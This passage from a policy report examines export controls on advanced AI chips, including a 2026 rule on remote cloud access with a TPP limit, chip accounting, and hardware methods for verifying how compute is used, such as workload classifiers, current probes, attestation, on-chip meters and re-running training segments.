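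The March text also lets the Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. That record would be the nearest thing to a national registry, but the Department wouldn't have to keep it, and it would leave out chips in the United States. Location data also wouldn't let anyone switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong country.

### Import declarations and power data

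According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Import declarations give a government a count that does not depend on the exporter. But customs codes generally group AI servers with other computers, so officials also need the chip model. If Malaysia applies the word "GPU" literally, operators would not have to declare TPUs or Trainium chips.

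Power data can show whether a declaration is plausible. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a site that declared 8,000 H100s should need about 10.2 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the site never draws more than 5 megawatts, about half the chips may be idle, in storage or somewhere else. If it draws 20 megawatts, it probably contains other machines that the operator has not declared as GPUs, or has a very inefficient cooling system.

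Power data cannot identify those machines, because the same 10.2 megawatts would run about 98,000 NorthPole cards, at the 104 watts per card that IBM reported for a complete rack. It is even harder to infer from power use what the chips are doing.

| Method | What it establishes | What it misses | Use with unusual hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Moves that nobody reports | Any chip its maker has to register |
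| Location check | The greatest distance of a chip from a known server | Chips that are offline | Only chips with a secure key |
| Import declaration | How many chips entered a country | Domestic chips and later moves | Depends on the wording of the form |
| Facility power | Roughly how much hardware is running | The type of chip, and idle chips | Any chip, though efficient ones are easy to overlook |

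If officials could use only one of these methods, it should be the registry, because the others need a list of chips to check against. Location checks are the cheapest way to check chips that support them, based on an Infobae report that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington found them cheaper than the Act's other options. Officials would need to inspect other chips, using import and power data to help decide where to go first.

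### Finding the missing chips

An official can find missing chips by comparing what each company received with what it passed on, kept or destroyed. Suppose a foundry makes 2,000 wafers of one design in a year, with 60 dies on each, and every finished chip contains one die.

| Step | Made, held or received | Accounted for | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry to packager | 120,000 dies | 100,000 finished chips and 19,500 scrapped dies | 500 dies |
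| Designer | 4,000 chips in stock and 100,000 from the packager | 97,000 shipped and 7,000 in stock | 0 |
| Delivery | 97,000 chips shipped | 93,500 received and 2,000 in transit | 1,500 chips |
| Operators | 40,000 chips already held and 93,500 received | 129,900 counted on site and 3,000 retired | 600 chips |

The records do not account for 2,100 finished chips and 500 dies. Some may be waiting for repair, or in a shipment that someone entered twice, so the official would next ask the companies to match serial numbers. The November rule requires a licence for serving Chinese companies from a foreign data centre once the computing power reaches a set threshold. If the 2,100 missing chips were as fast as H100s, their combined computing power would be nearly three times that threshold.

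The result depends on the scrap record, because without it the official would have to guess what share of the dies worked. A guess of 80% to 90% gives between 96,000 and 108,000 finished chips, a range of 12,000, which is almost six times the number of missing chips.

Some chips reported as retired may also be missing. If operators report retiring 3,000 chips but recyclers certify the destruction of only 2,600, the other 400 may still work. The table does not show this gap because it uses the operators' figure.

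Totals can also balance by accident. If one operator is missing 300 chips and another has 300 that it never registered, the sum is correct and only checking serial numbers would reveal the problem. The same can happen when officials convert different chips into H100 equivalents before comparing totals. An Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100s, so 2,300 unregistered H100s would conceal the loss of 1,000 Ironwoods. Officials therefore need a separate table for each chip model.

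## Licensing access to chips, including over the cloud

A licence for a shipment of chips controls who receives them, but not who uses them afterwards. A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send over its program and training text, and download the finished model. If the chips went legally from the packager to Malaysia and never left, a registry and a location check would both show them where they should be.

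For years, the US government did not count renting out access to chips over the cloud as exporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

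The position became less clear in October 2023, when BIS began to require a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether this included chips that such a company only rented. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to rent computing power to Chinese customers. One of these companies is Singapore-based Megaspeed, which US officials also suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but it did not forbid the rentals.

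### The 12-million limit

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP scores (peak speed multiplied by bit length). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

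The table shows how many chips of one kind it takes to exceed the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| TPU 8i | 40,400 or 80,800, depending on which label is right | 298 or 149 |
| TPU Ironwood | 36,912 | 326 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |

The limit is low compared with earlier rules. 758 H100s fill 95 servers and draw a little under a megawatt, about a tenth of the size that BIS told exporters in 2025 to examine. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

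TPP measures speed, so the limit depends on how much computing power a customer has at once, regardless of how long the customer keeps it. A company that rents 758 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, but one that rents 750 for three years does not, even though it could do far more training.

BIS also leaves unclear whether operators must add up the computing power that different customers rent. It refers in one passage to access for "an entity" and in another to access for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 7 million TPP at the same site, their total of 14 million exceeds the limit, but neither company exceeds it alone. A cautious operator would use the total until BIS clarifies this.

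### Licensing a mixed group of chips

Suppose the operator of a large data centre in Norway orders 500 H200s and 200 MI325Xs, which it intends to rent to a company in Singapore. The supplier has to work out whether it needs a licence:

1. It identifies the covered chips. Both models are in the upper tier of entry 3A090, so both count.
2. It adds up their TPP. The H200s contribute 500 × 15,832, or 7,916,000, and the MI325Xs contribute 200 × 20,919, or 4,183,800. The total is 12,099,800, which is less than 1% over the limit.
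3. It finds the ultimate customer. The supplier asks the operator who owns and controls the Singapore company. If its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, all 700 chips count.
4. It checks for linked sites. If the customer took only 400 of the H200s, the total would be about 10.5 million. But if it also rented 100 H200s at a second site that worked together with the first, the total would return to 12.1 million.
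5. It applies for a licence or refuses the order. BIS decides case by case.

Small differences in a chip's rating can determine whether an order exceeds the limit. Rounding the MI325X's speed to 2.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second lowers its TPP from 20,919 to 20,800. The order above exceeds the limit with either figure. With 495 H200s instead of 500, it would exceed the limit using the precise figure (12.02 million) but not the rounded one (11.997 million). BIS could avoid disputes over rounding by publishing a TPP for each covered chip.

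The supplier must also check an older rule from 2023, which BIS now interprets as covering chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is a restricted company. A company meets this test if it uses more than half of the site's computing power. The test has no minimum size. If a Chinese company uses 60 of the 100 H200s in a small data centre, the supplier needs a licence even though those 60 chips total less than a million TPP.

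### Checking the customer's customers

The third step is the hardest, because the supplier usually deals only with the data centre. Under the rule, the supplier should obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, which should cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead.

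An operator has to check who a customer's models are for, as well as who owns the customer. Holland & Knight notes that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Company registers can help with ownership, but they do not show whom a customer trains models for, so the operator will often have to rely on what the customer tells it.

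The duty continues after delivery. If an operator later starts renting chips to a restricted company above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this rule. Katten advises operators to track the TPP they allocate to each customer group. It also advises them to write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit or suspend a customer.

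The January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users. Shortly before the November rule, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Nvidia's condition is close to BIS's test for a primary user, but it sets no absolute limit, and 49% of the computing power in a very large data centre could be many times 12 million TPP.

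### Recommendation systems and existing customers

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content for users of online shops or social media. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify for this exemption. The supplier must report an exempt arrangement to BIS.

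This exemption depends on how the operator uses the chips, which can change within a day. A group of H200s that ranks videos during the day and trains a language model at night would not qualify, because the definition requires exclusive use. The rule also contradicts itself, according to Katten, because the introduction gives operators that serve recommendation systems 90 days before they need a licence, whereas the regulation exempts them.

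Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after it took effect, or "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though 12 million TPP is the natural reading. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that it is unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but receives no licence before the deadline. BIS also has not explained what it will consider when reviewing applications. An operator therefore can't predict whether it will be able to fulfil a long rental contract.

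### Chips that may add nothing to the total

The rule does not cover a data centre with no chips or computers that meet the export definitions, however much computing power it rents out. For example, a rack of 288 NorthPole cards has a combined TPP of about 460,000, so 27 racks would exceed 12 million, but NorthPole is below the thresholds in 3A090.

Law firms describe total TPP differently for sites that have both covered and uncovered chips. National Law Review defines aggregate TPP as the sum across "all the chips in a group", while WilmerHale includes only advanced chips and the listed equipment that contains them. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s and 500 H20s. The H100s have a total TPP of 11.08 million, and the H20s, which are below the export thresholds, have 1.18 million. The company exceeds the limit only if the H20s count.

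Servers with several kinds of chip raise the same problem. A server with one H100 and seven H20s is listed equipment because of the H100. Counting only the H100 gives a total processing performance of 15,832, but counting the whole server gives 32,408, about twice as much.

WilmerHale's reading fits the list of covered items better, and it spares suppliers from rating every minor chip in a building. But it would undercount a reinforcement-learning run that used H100s for training and H20s for sampling. BIS could count uncovered accelerators whenever a customer uses them together with covered ones, and continue to ignore ordinary processors.

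Purely analog or photonic chips have no TPP, so they add nothing on either reading. How much a partly analog chip adds depends on whether its analog part counts, which is unsettled.

Quantum processors have no TPP either, and the rule does not cover the separate export entry for quantum computers. BIS's older position that renting out computing capacity is not an export presumably still applies to them, so a foreign company could use a quantum processor through a cloud without affecting the total. Any GPUs that the service provides alongside it would count; 64 H100s, for example, would add about a million TPP, or 8% of the limit. If quantum processors become useful for training AI, a rule on renting them would need its own limit.

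### Accelerators that customers can only rent

The rule also applies to chips that customers can only rent, such as Trainium and most TPUs, if the cloud company installs them abroad. The location of the data centre determines which licences the company may need.

| Location | Licence to install covered chips | Licence to serve restricted companies above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
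| Most of Europe | No | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients if the supplier files monthly reports | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Usually, with a presumption of approval | Yes |

The exception for US-headquartered companies applies only to the destination licence. Google would not need a licence to install Ironwoods in Singapore, but it would need one to rent 326 of them to a Chinese company. A full pod of 9,216 chips has a TPP of 340 million, 28 times the limit, so renting out even a small share of a pod can require a licence.

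A cloud company that designs its own chips, such as Google, is both the supplier and the operator, so no second company can notice a weak check. When an operator buys Nvidia's chips, a separate supplier has to question it and can refuse to deliver. BIS could require an independent audit of customer checks at cloud companies that supply their own chips.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays there has not left the country. It therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that rents TPUs in Iowa. The US government can inspect a data centre in Iowa more easily than one in Malaysia, but the rule does not give the government a record of the customer.

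Some services sell a model's answers instead of time on chips. Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to run its own model, and 2% of the requests come from a Chinese customer. The chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which is above the limit, but 2% of that is only about 317,000. Counting every chip would require a licence for a small amount of Chinese use. Counting only the customer's share is more sensible, provided the company keeps records of it.

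### Work divided between sites or providers

Operators increasingly run distant sites as one system. In October 2026, the cloud company WhiteFibre began renting out two data centres 83 kilometres apart, connected by 12 strands of optical fibre, as a single GPU cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The November rule would treat a similar arrangement outside the United States as "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Both digital links and dedicated cables count.

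This definition suits one operator with several buildings, but it is harder to apply to unrelated providers. If a restricted company rents 8 million TPP from each of two providers, it has 16 million, but each provider knows of only its own half. The company could train one model at both sites by exchanging weight updates every few hours. Its own software would then connect the sites, and it is unclear whether that makes them linked under the rule. Even if it does, the duty to get a licence depends on knowledge, and neither provider would normally know about the other.

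Providers could find such arrangements only by sharing customer data, which they have commercial reasons to avoid. It would be better for each provider to report its large restricted customers to BIS, which could add up each customer's rentals across providers. The reporting threshold would have to be well below 12 million TPP, because otherwise providers would report only customers that already need a licence.

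### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, now revoked, relied on reports instead of licences. It directed the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their service to train a very large model. Until the Department set its own criteria, "very large" meant that training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a single-site cluster with links of over 100 gigabits a second and a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. Companies that owned such a cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

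| | Executive Order 14110 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Report to the government | Obtain a licence |
| Measure of speed | Operations a second, at any precision | TPP |
| Size in H100s | About 50,000 by 8-bit speed, or 100,000 by 16-bit speed | 758 |
| Separate sites | Not combined | Combined if they are linked |
| Customers | Any foreign customer | Companies from restricted countries |
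| Data centres in the United States | Included | Not included |

The order's test was easy to apply to a single large cluster of identical chips but less suited to mixed hardware. It did not specify a numerical precision, so about 9,900 TPU 8i chips would reach 10²⁰ operations a second by Google's 4-bit figure.

The link condition could also mean that a mixed cluster counts as several smaller ones. In the HETHUB experiment, machines with different makers' chips communicated at only 25 gigabits a second. Under the order, the machines with each maker's chips would have counted as a separate cluster, although they all trained the same model in the same place. The November rule adds up all the covered chips that a customer uses at one site, regardless of the speed of their links.

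The order had the advantage of including American data centres. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. A similar reporting duty with a lower threshold would cover rentals in the United States, which the November rule omits, and would burden customers less than a licence requirement.

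### Objections

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for everything in the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, but a foreign company that rents out chips in its own country is providing a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed the extra power. The bill has passed the House but has not become law.

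BIS answers that the new control is a "logical extension of existing controls". The licence applies to the hardware and its intended use, and BIS treats a change in that use as a transfer within the foreign country. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, since a government that can refuse an export can also attach conditions to it. It is weaker for chips already abroad, particularly if the current operator never dealt with the American supplier.

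The weakest part is BIS's claim that its 2023 rule always covered data centres used mainly by restricted companies. BIS now tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But its earlier opinions excluded providing computing capacity as a service, and the bill's sponsor told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports. A company that relied on those statements could reasonably complain.

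There is also some doubt about who will interpret the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

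Chip companies object to the cost of export controls in general. In comments on an earlier rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) argued that overseas markets provide more than 80% of American chip companies' sales and help pay for research. That figure includes every kind of chip, so it overstates what is at stake here. The more direct burden is that suppliers must now examine the customers of every foreign data centre they serve, even if most of those data centres have no restricted customers. BIS could reduce this work by letting all of a data centre's suppliers rely on a single audited check.

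Allied countries may also resent American control over whom their data centres serve. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", and a Malaysian or Brazilian operator that loses customers might agree. Katten correctly replies that data centres in places such as Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers. But in the five newly controlled countries, operators headquartered outside the US need a licence even for ordinary customers. This gives them a reason to consider Chinese accelerators, although Huawei still sells almost all of its chips in China. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats may secure cooperation in the short term, but BIS will need the same governments' help to check who is using the chips.

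## Checking what mixed hardware is used for

An inspector can't check whether a customer kept to its licence's limits on chip use, or whether its compute report is accurate, without evidence of what the machines actually did.

Methods for checking what hardware is used for differ in how much they require. Cloud companies already keep billing records, and an inspector can measure power and network traffic from outside a chip. A workload classifier also needs recordings of known work for comparison. Attestation requires a secret key inside the chip, and an on-chip meter requires a new chip design. To re-run part of a computation, the inspector needs the developer's code, data and saved weights.

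Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated their readiness on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table gives the ratings for these methods and what each assumes about the chip.

| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Assumption about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Currently deployable | Its peak speed is known |
| Power measurement | Currently deployable for finding large sites; near-term for recognising AI work | Its power use varies with the work |
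| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against customers who disguise their work | It behaves like the chips in the examples |
| Attestation | Near-term with commercial features; needs research to prove what a chip ran | It has a protected key and signed firmware |
| On-chip metering | Needs research | A circuit can count its operations |
| Re-running | Needs research | It gives nearly the same result each time |

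The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, made without an expert panel or new tests. Ansari acknowledges that the survey does not systematically assess neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. A method rated as deployable may therefore not work on those devices.

### Billing records, electricity and network traffic

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud companies already record, based partly on interviews with six of them. The companies keep billing records of chips and hours, which are hard for a customer to alter. They also log power use and traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some log how busy each chip is. The companies normally cannot see a customer's code or data.

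A provider can use these records to calculate the most compute a customer could have used, without knowing what the customer ran. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 Ironwood chips for 30 days. The chips could perform at most 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations at their 16-bit peak, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but 1.2 × 10²⁵ at their 8-bit peak, above the threshold. To rule out a run over the threshold, the provider would have to know which number format the customer used and that the customer rented nothing elsewhere. The calculation is impossible for spiking and quantum processors because they have no agreed peak speed.

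Electricity meters reveal less about what chips are doing. Ansari cites BLOOM, a large open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 1.5% of the power of a 10-megawatt site. Ordinary changes in customer demand could easily be larger.

Network traffic is more useful in a mixed cluster because it reveals which groups of chips work together. A service that only answers users loads new weights when the developer releases a new version. In every round of reinforcement learning, the training chips send the inference chips a full set of weights, which is 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. Repeated transfers of that size are good evidence that the inference chips belong to a training run. Training across distant sites is harder to recognise because the sites exchange data less often. In one run that Ansari cites,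 they exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

### Can a classifier recognise training?

To build a workload classifier, developers run known jobs, record measurements such as power draw and memory use, and label each recording. The classifier then compares new recordings with these examples.

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier could identify the type of neural network in each job, using recordings of deep-learning jobs only. They did not test whether it could distinguish AI from other work, or training from inference. Ansari and *Governing Through the Cloud* both cite the study's 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but Ansari describes it as success in identifying AI training.

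The data also came from a single cluster of Nvidia V100 GPUs. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs that cover the ten architectures in 26 variants. Many jobs used several GPUs, so there were 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues do not say whether they kept recordings of the same job together when they split the data into training and test sets. If similar recordings ended up in both sets, the accuracy on new jobs would be below 95%. The study shows that different networks leave different traces on one kind of GPU, which is much less than a regulator needs.

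A newer experiment is closer to the regulator's problem. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to decide whether a GPU was training a model. It used nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.1% of the other work for training.

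Those error rates are low for a single chip but would produce many false alarms in a large cluster. Suppose 100 of 8,000 chips are being used for training without permission. The classifier would flag 99 of them but also wrongly flag about 242 other chips, so roughly 70% of its flags would be wrong. An inspector could use the flags to decide where to look, but not as proof.

The classifier worked well on Nvidia GPU models that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained each version on data from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth. The lowest score on undisguised work was for the B200, reported as 99.4% in the paper's text and 99.8% in a table. Classifiers trained on data from a single consumer GPU, however, often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. A regulator should therefore collect examples from a wide range of chips.

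These studies report no comparable result for TPUs, Trainium or any other maker's chips. Checking what those chips are used for would require equivalent readings and probably new examples. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to be the hardest feature to disguise, since training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. But energy efficiency can vary by more than that between chips, as the ninefold gap between NorthPole and a busy H100 showed. An energy limit that separates training from inference on one chip could therefore fail on another.

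Disguised work is also harder to recognise. The classifier recognised between 43% and 87% of disguised training when the people disguising it had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a method missing from its examples. Once the examples included that method, the classifier recognised all of the disguised training. All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that chips would need new hardware protections to guarantee this when the operator controls the machine.

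Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a chip's use of 8-bit numbers an unreliable sign that it is only running a finished model, because developers have also trained large models in 8-bit formats. They think it would be more useful to monitor whether the weights in memory keep changing, and estimate that such monitoring could take up to three years to develop.

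Even a correct label can mislead an inspector. In a reinforcement-learning run, a classifier would correctly label the chips that generate samples as doing inference, but their operations may count towards the model's training compute. The inspector therefore has to know which other chips use their output.

### Measuring current from outside

A probe clipped around a GPU's power cable avoids false readings because the operator's software does not control it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples of current from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the weights.

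Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. The inspector records the GPU's current during the declared work. A program learns the normal pattern and raises an alarm when the current no longer fits it, so the inspector needs no examples of forbidden work.

Kimpson tested this on one Nvidia H200 running a small model of 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 periods of hidden training that Kimpson scored, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the GPU was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour, so the true false-alarm rate during text generation could be as high as about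 six an hour.

The method depends on good reference recordings. When these contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, which is easy to notice. A less obvious failure occurred when Kimpson trained the program on text generation alone but set the alarm level using idle periods as well. The monitor then raised no false alarms, but it missed all 188 periods it should have flagged.

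A small amount of training during the reference recordings could also cause the monitor to miss later training, so inspectors need to witness the recordings. They also need to spread them over several days, because a short recording from one day did not match later days well. They should then run known training to check that the alarm works. Ordinary training is not a sufficient test, because a faulty monitor may detect it but miss training that more closely resembles the declared work.

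An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and a scientific calculation sets it off as readily as training does. The method is therefore a poor way to identify training. It is promising for unusual hardware, because an inspector could record the declared work of any chip, but nobody has shown that it works on inference or analog chips. An analog chip's stored weights drift over time, which may change the current the chip draws for the same work.

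### Signed statements from the chip

Attestation gives an inspector evidence from inside the chip. On Nvidia's H100 it works roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia fuses a secret key into the GPU during manufacture.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature.
3. An inspector sends a random number, so that an old answer cannot pass as a new one.
4. The GPU signs a report of its identity and configuration together with that number.
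5. Software on a trusted processor checks the signature.

This establishes that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but not yet what the GPU computed. Ansari describes possible extensions that would prove, for example, that a developer ran a particular safety test or kept total compute below a limit. Ansari also reports, citing an earlier design paper, that the protected mode did not support jobs spread over several GPUs and that Nvidia planned to add this. Large training runs need that support, so an inspector should check whether the current product has it.

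Attestation is less informative when some chips don't support it. In the 60-day run described earlier, 4,000 chips trained a model and 8,000 others generated samples. Suppose attestation shows that the training chips performed 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but the sampling chips cannot be checked this way. At their peak, the sampling chips could have performed another 2.07 × 10²⁵. The total could therefore be anywhere from 8.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the EU threshold.

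A single chip can matter just as much if all the data passes through it. Suppose chips A, B and C hold successive layers of a model and only B cannot attest. A can sign a record of what it sent, and C of what it received, but neither record proves that B used the declared weights to compute its output. B might have run different layers or sent a copy of the data elsewhere.

The inspector can partly close this gap by repeating B's calculation on a trusted chip. Encrypted links would also help establish which chips belong to the cluster, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They warn that such mechanisms must work with many chip designs and network layouts, which is difficult when each company has its own keys, firmware and report format.

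Ansari argues that the hardware is secure enough if tampering would cost a company more than obeying the rule, and if tampering by a government with its own chip laboratories would leave traces that inspectors can find. This standard is sensible because opening and editing chips one at a time is impractical for a cluster of thousands. A flaw that someone inserts during design or manufacturing is more dangerous because every chip would contain it. With mixed hardware, inspectors have to trust several designers and factories.

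### Meters inside the chip

An on-chip meter would count operations directly, so an inspector would not need to estimate them from hours and peak speed. Ansari compares three designs.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many small blocks | Thousands of circuits spread over the chip each reduce a "usage allowance" as the chip works | Each block is exposed to attack |
| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors all instructions and data that enter or leave the AI chip | One successful attack defeats the whole meter; nobody has published its effect on speed |
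| Existing counters | The maker adapts counters that the chip already uses for debugging | Anyone who controls the firmware may be able to change them |

Each of the small blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

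The guarantee processor is easier to protect because designers can concentrate their defences on one enclosure. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and may disable itself permanently. It could also sign records of the data and methods used in training. Ansari favours this design for international agreements and the adapted counters for domestic rules in the near term, when cloud companies cooperate.

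Nobody had built a working version of the first two designs when Ansari reviewed them. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, which would then take four years to become widespread. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. For a mixed cluster, the date depends on the slowest chip designer, and older chips without meters may remain in use after that.

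Meters from several companies would also have to count operations the same way. Suppose the training chips in the 60-day run count each multiply-accumulate as one operation, while the sampling chips count it as two. The training meters would show 4.15 × 10²⁴ and the sampling meters 2.1 × 10²⁴. An inspector who added them would get about 6.2 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold, although the correct total, 1.04 × 10²⁵, is above it.

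The meters also need a shared label for each job. Otherwise, the inspector cannot tell which of a chip's operations belonged to the training run and which served customers. The record should also mark repeated calculations, because developers may leave those out of the reported total.

All three designs count digital operations. An analog chip could have a simpler meter, a counter in its digital control circuits that records each use of the analog grid. Each use of a 512-by-256 grid is equivalent to 262,144 operations, so a million uses would equal about 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations. A spiking chip's counter would have to record spikes, and regulators would still need to agree on how to convert spikes into operations.

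### Re-running a sample of the work

The most direct check of a declared computation is to do part of it again. Ansari describes proposals that work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data the model used between one save and the next.
2. The developer gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy, which makes later changes detectable.
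3. After the run, the inspector picks some segments at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved weights, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved copy.

The inspector can repeat a random sample of the run's segments instead of the whole run. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified ten of them. An inspector who repeats 100 has about a 65% chance of picking at least one false segment. For the 60-day run, this would take a tenth of the training operations, or about six days on 4,000 chips like the originals. Repeating 300 segments raises the chance to about 97% but takes three times as long.

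This method can show that a log is false, but it cannot reveal training that the developer never logged, so the inspector still needs to compare the log with the hours each chip was in use. Ansari classes the protocols as research and reports no error rates for them on any hardware.

Comparing the results is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Both answers are correct under the chip's rounding rule. Chips with different arithmetic grids add numbers in different orders, and training carries each small difference into the next step.

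The inspector therefore needs a tolerance wide enough for honest developers to pass the check but narrow enough to catch false segments. A fair way to set it is to repeat the same segment several times on each kind of chip and measure how much honest results differ. The 1.2% difference in training error from the Shanghai tests cannot serve as a tolerance for the weights, because two models with different weights can have equally large errors. To use the narrowest tolerance, the inspector would need the same chips, software and division of layers as the developer.

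Generated text raises a similar problem, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word, and everything after it may then differ. The inspector can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer into the model and checking whether each word was a likely choice at that point. This is also faster than generating the answer again.

Analog chips add noise that varies between runs. Suppose a column should give a total of 26 but returns 25.6 on one run and 26.3 on the next. An inspector who allows an error of 0.5 would accept both readings, but would also accept a small change to the stored weights. With an input of 5, for example, raising a weight from 4 to 4.05 adds only 0.25 to the total. Averaging 100 readings makes random noise about ten times smaller, so the inspector could then notice the change.

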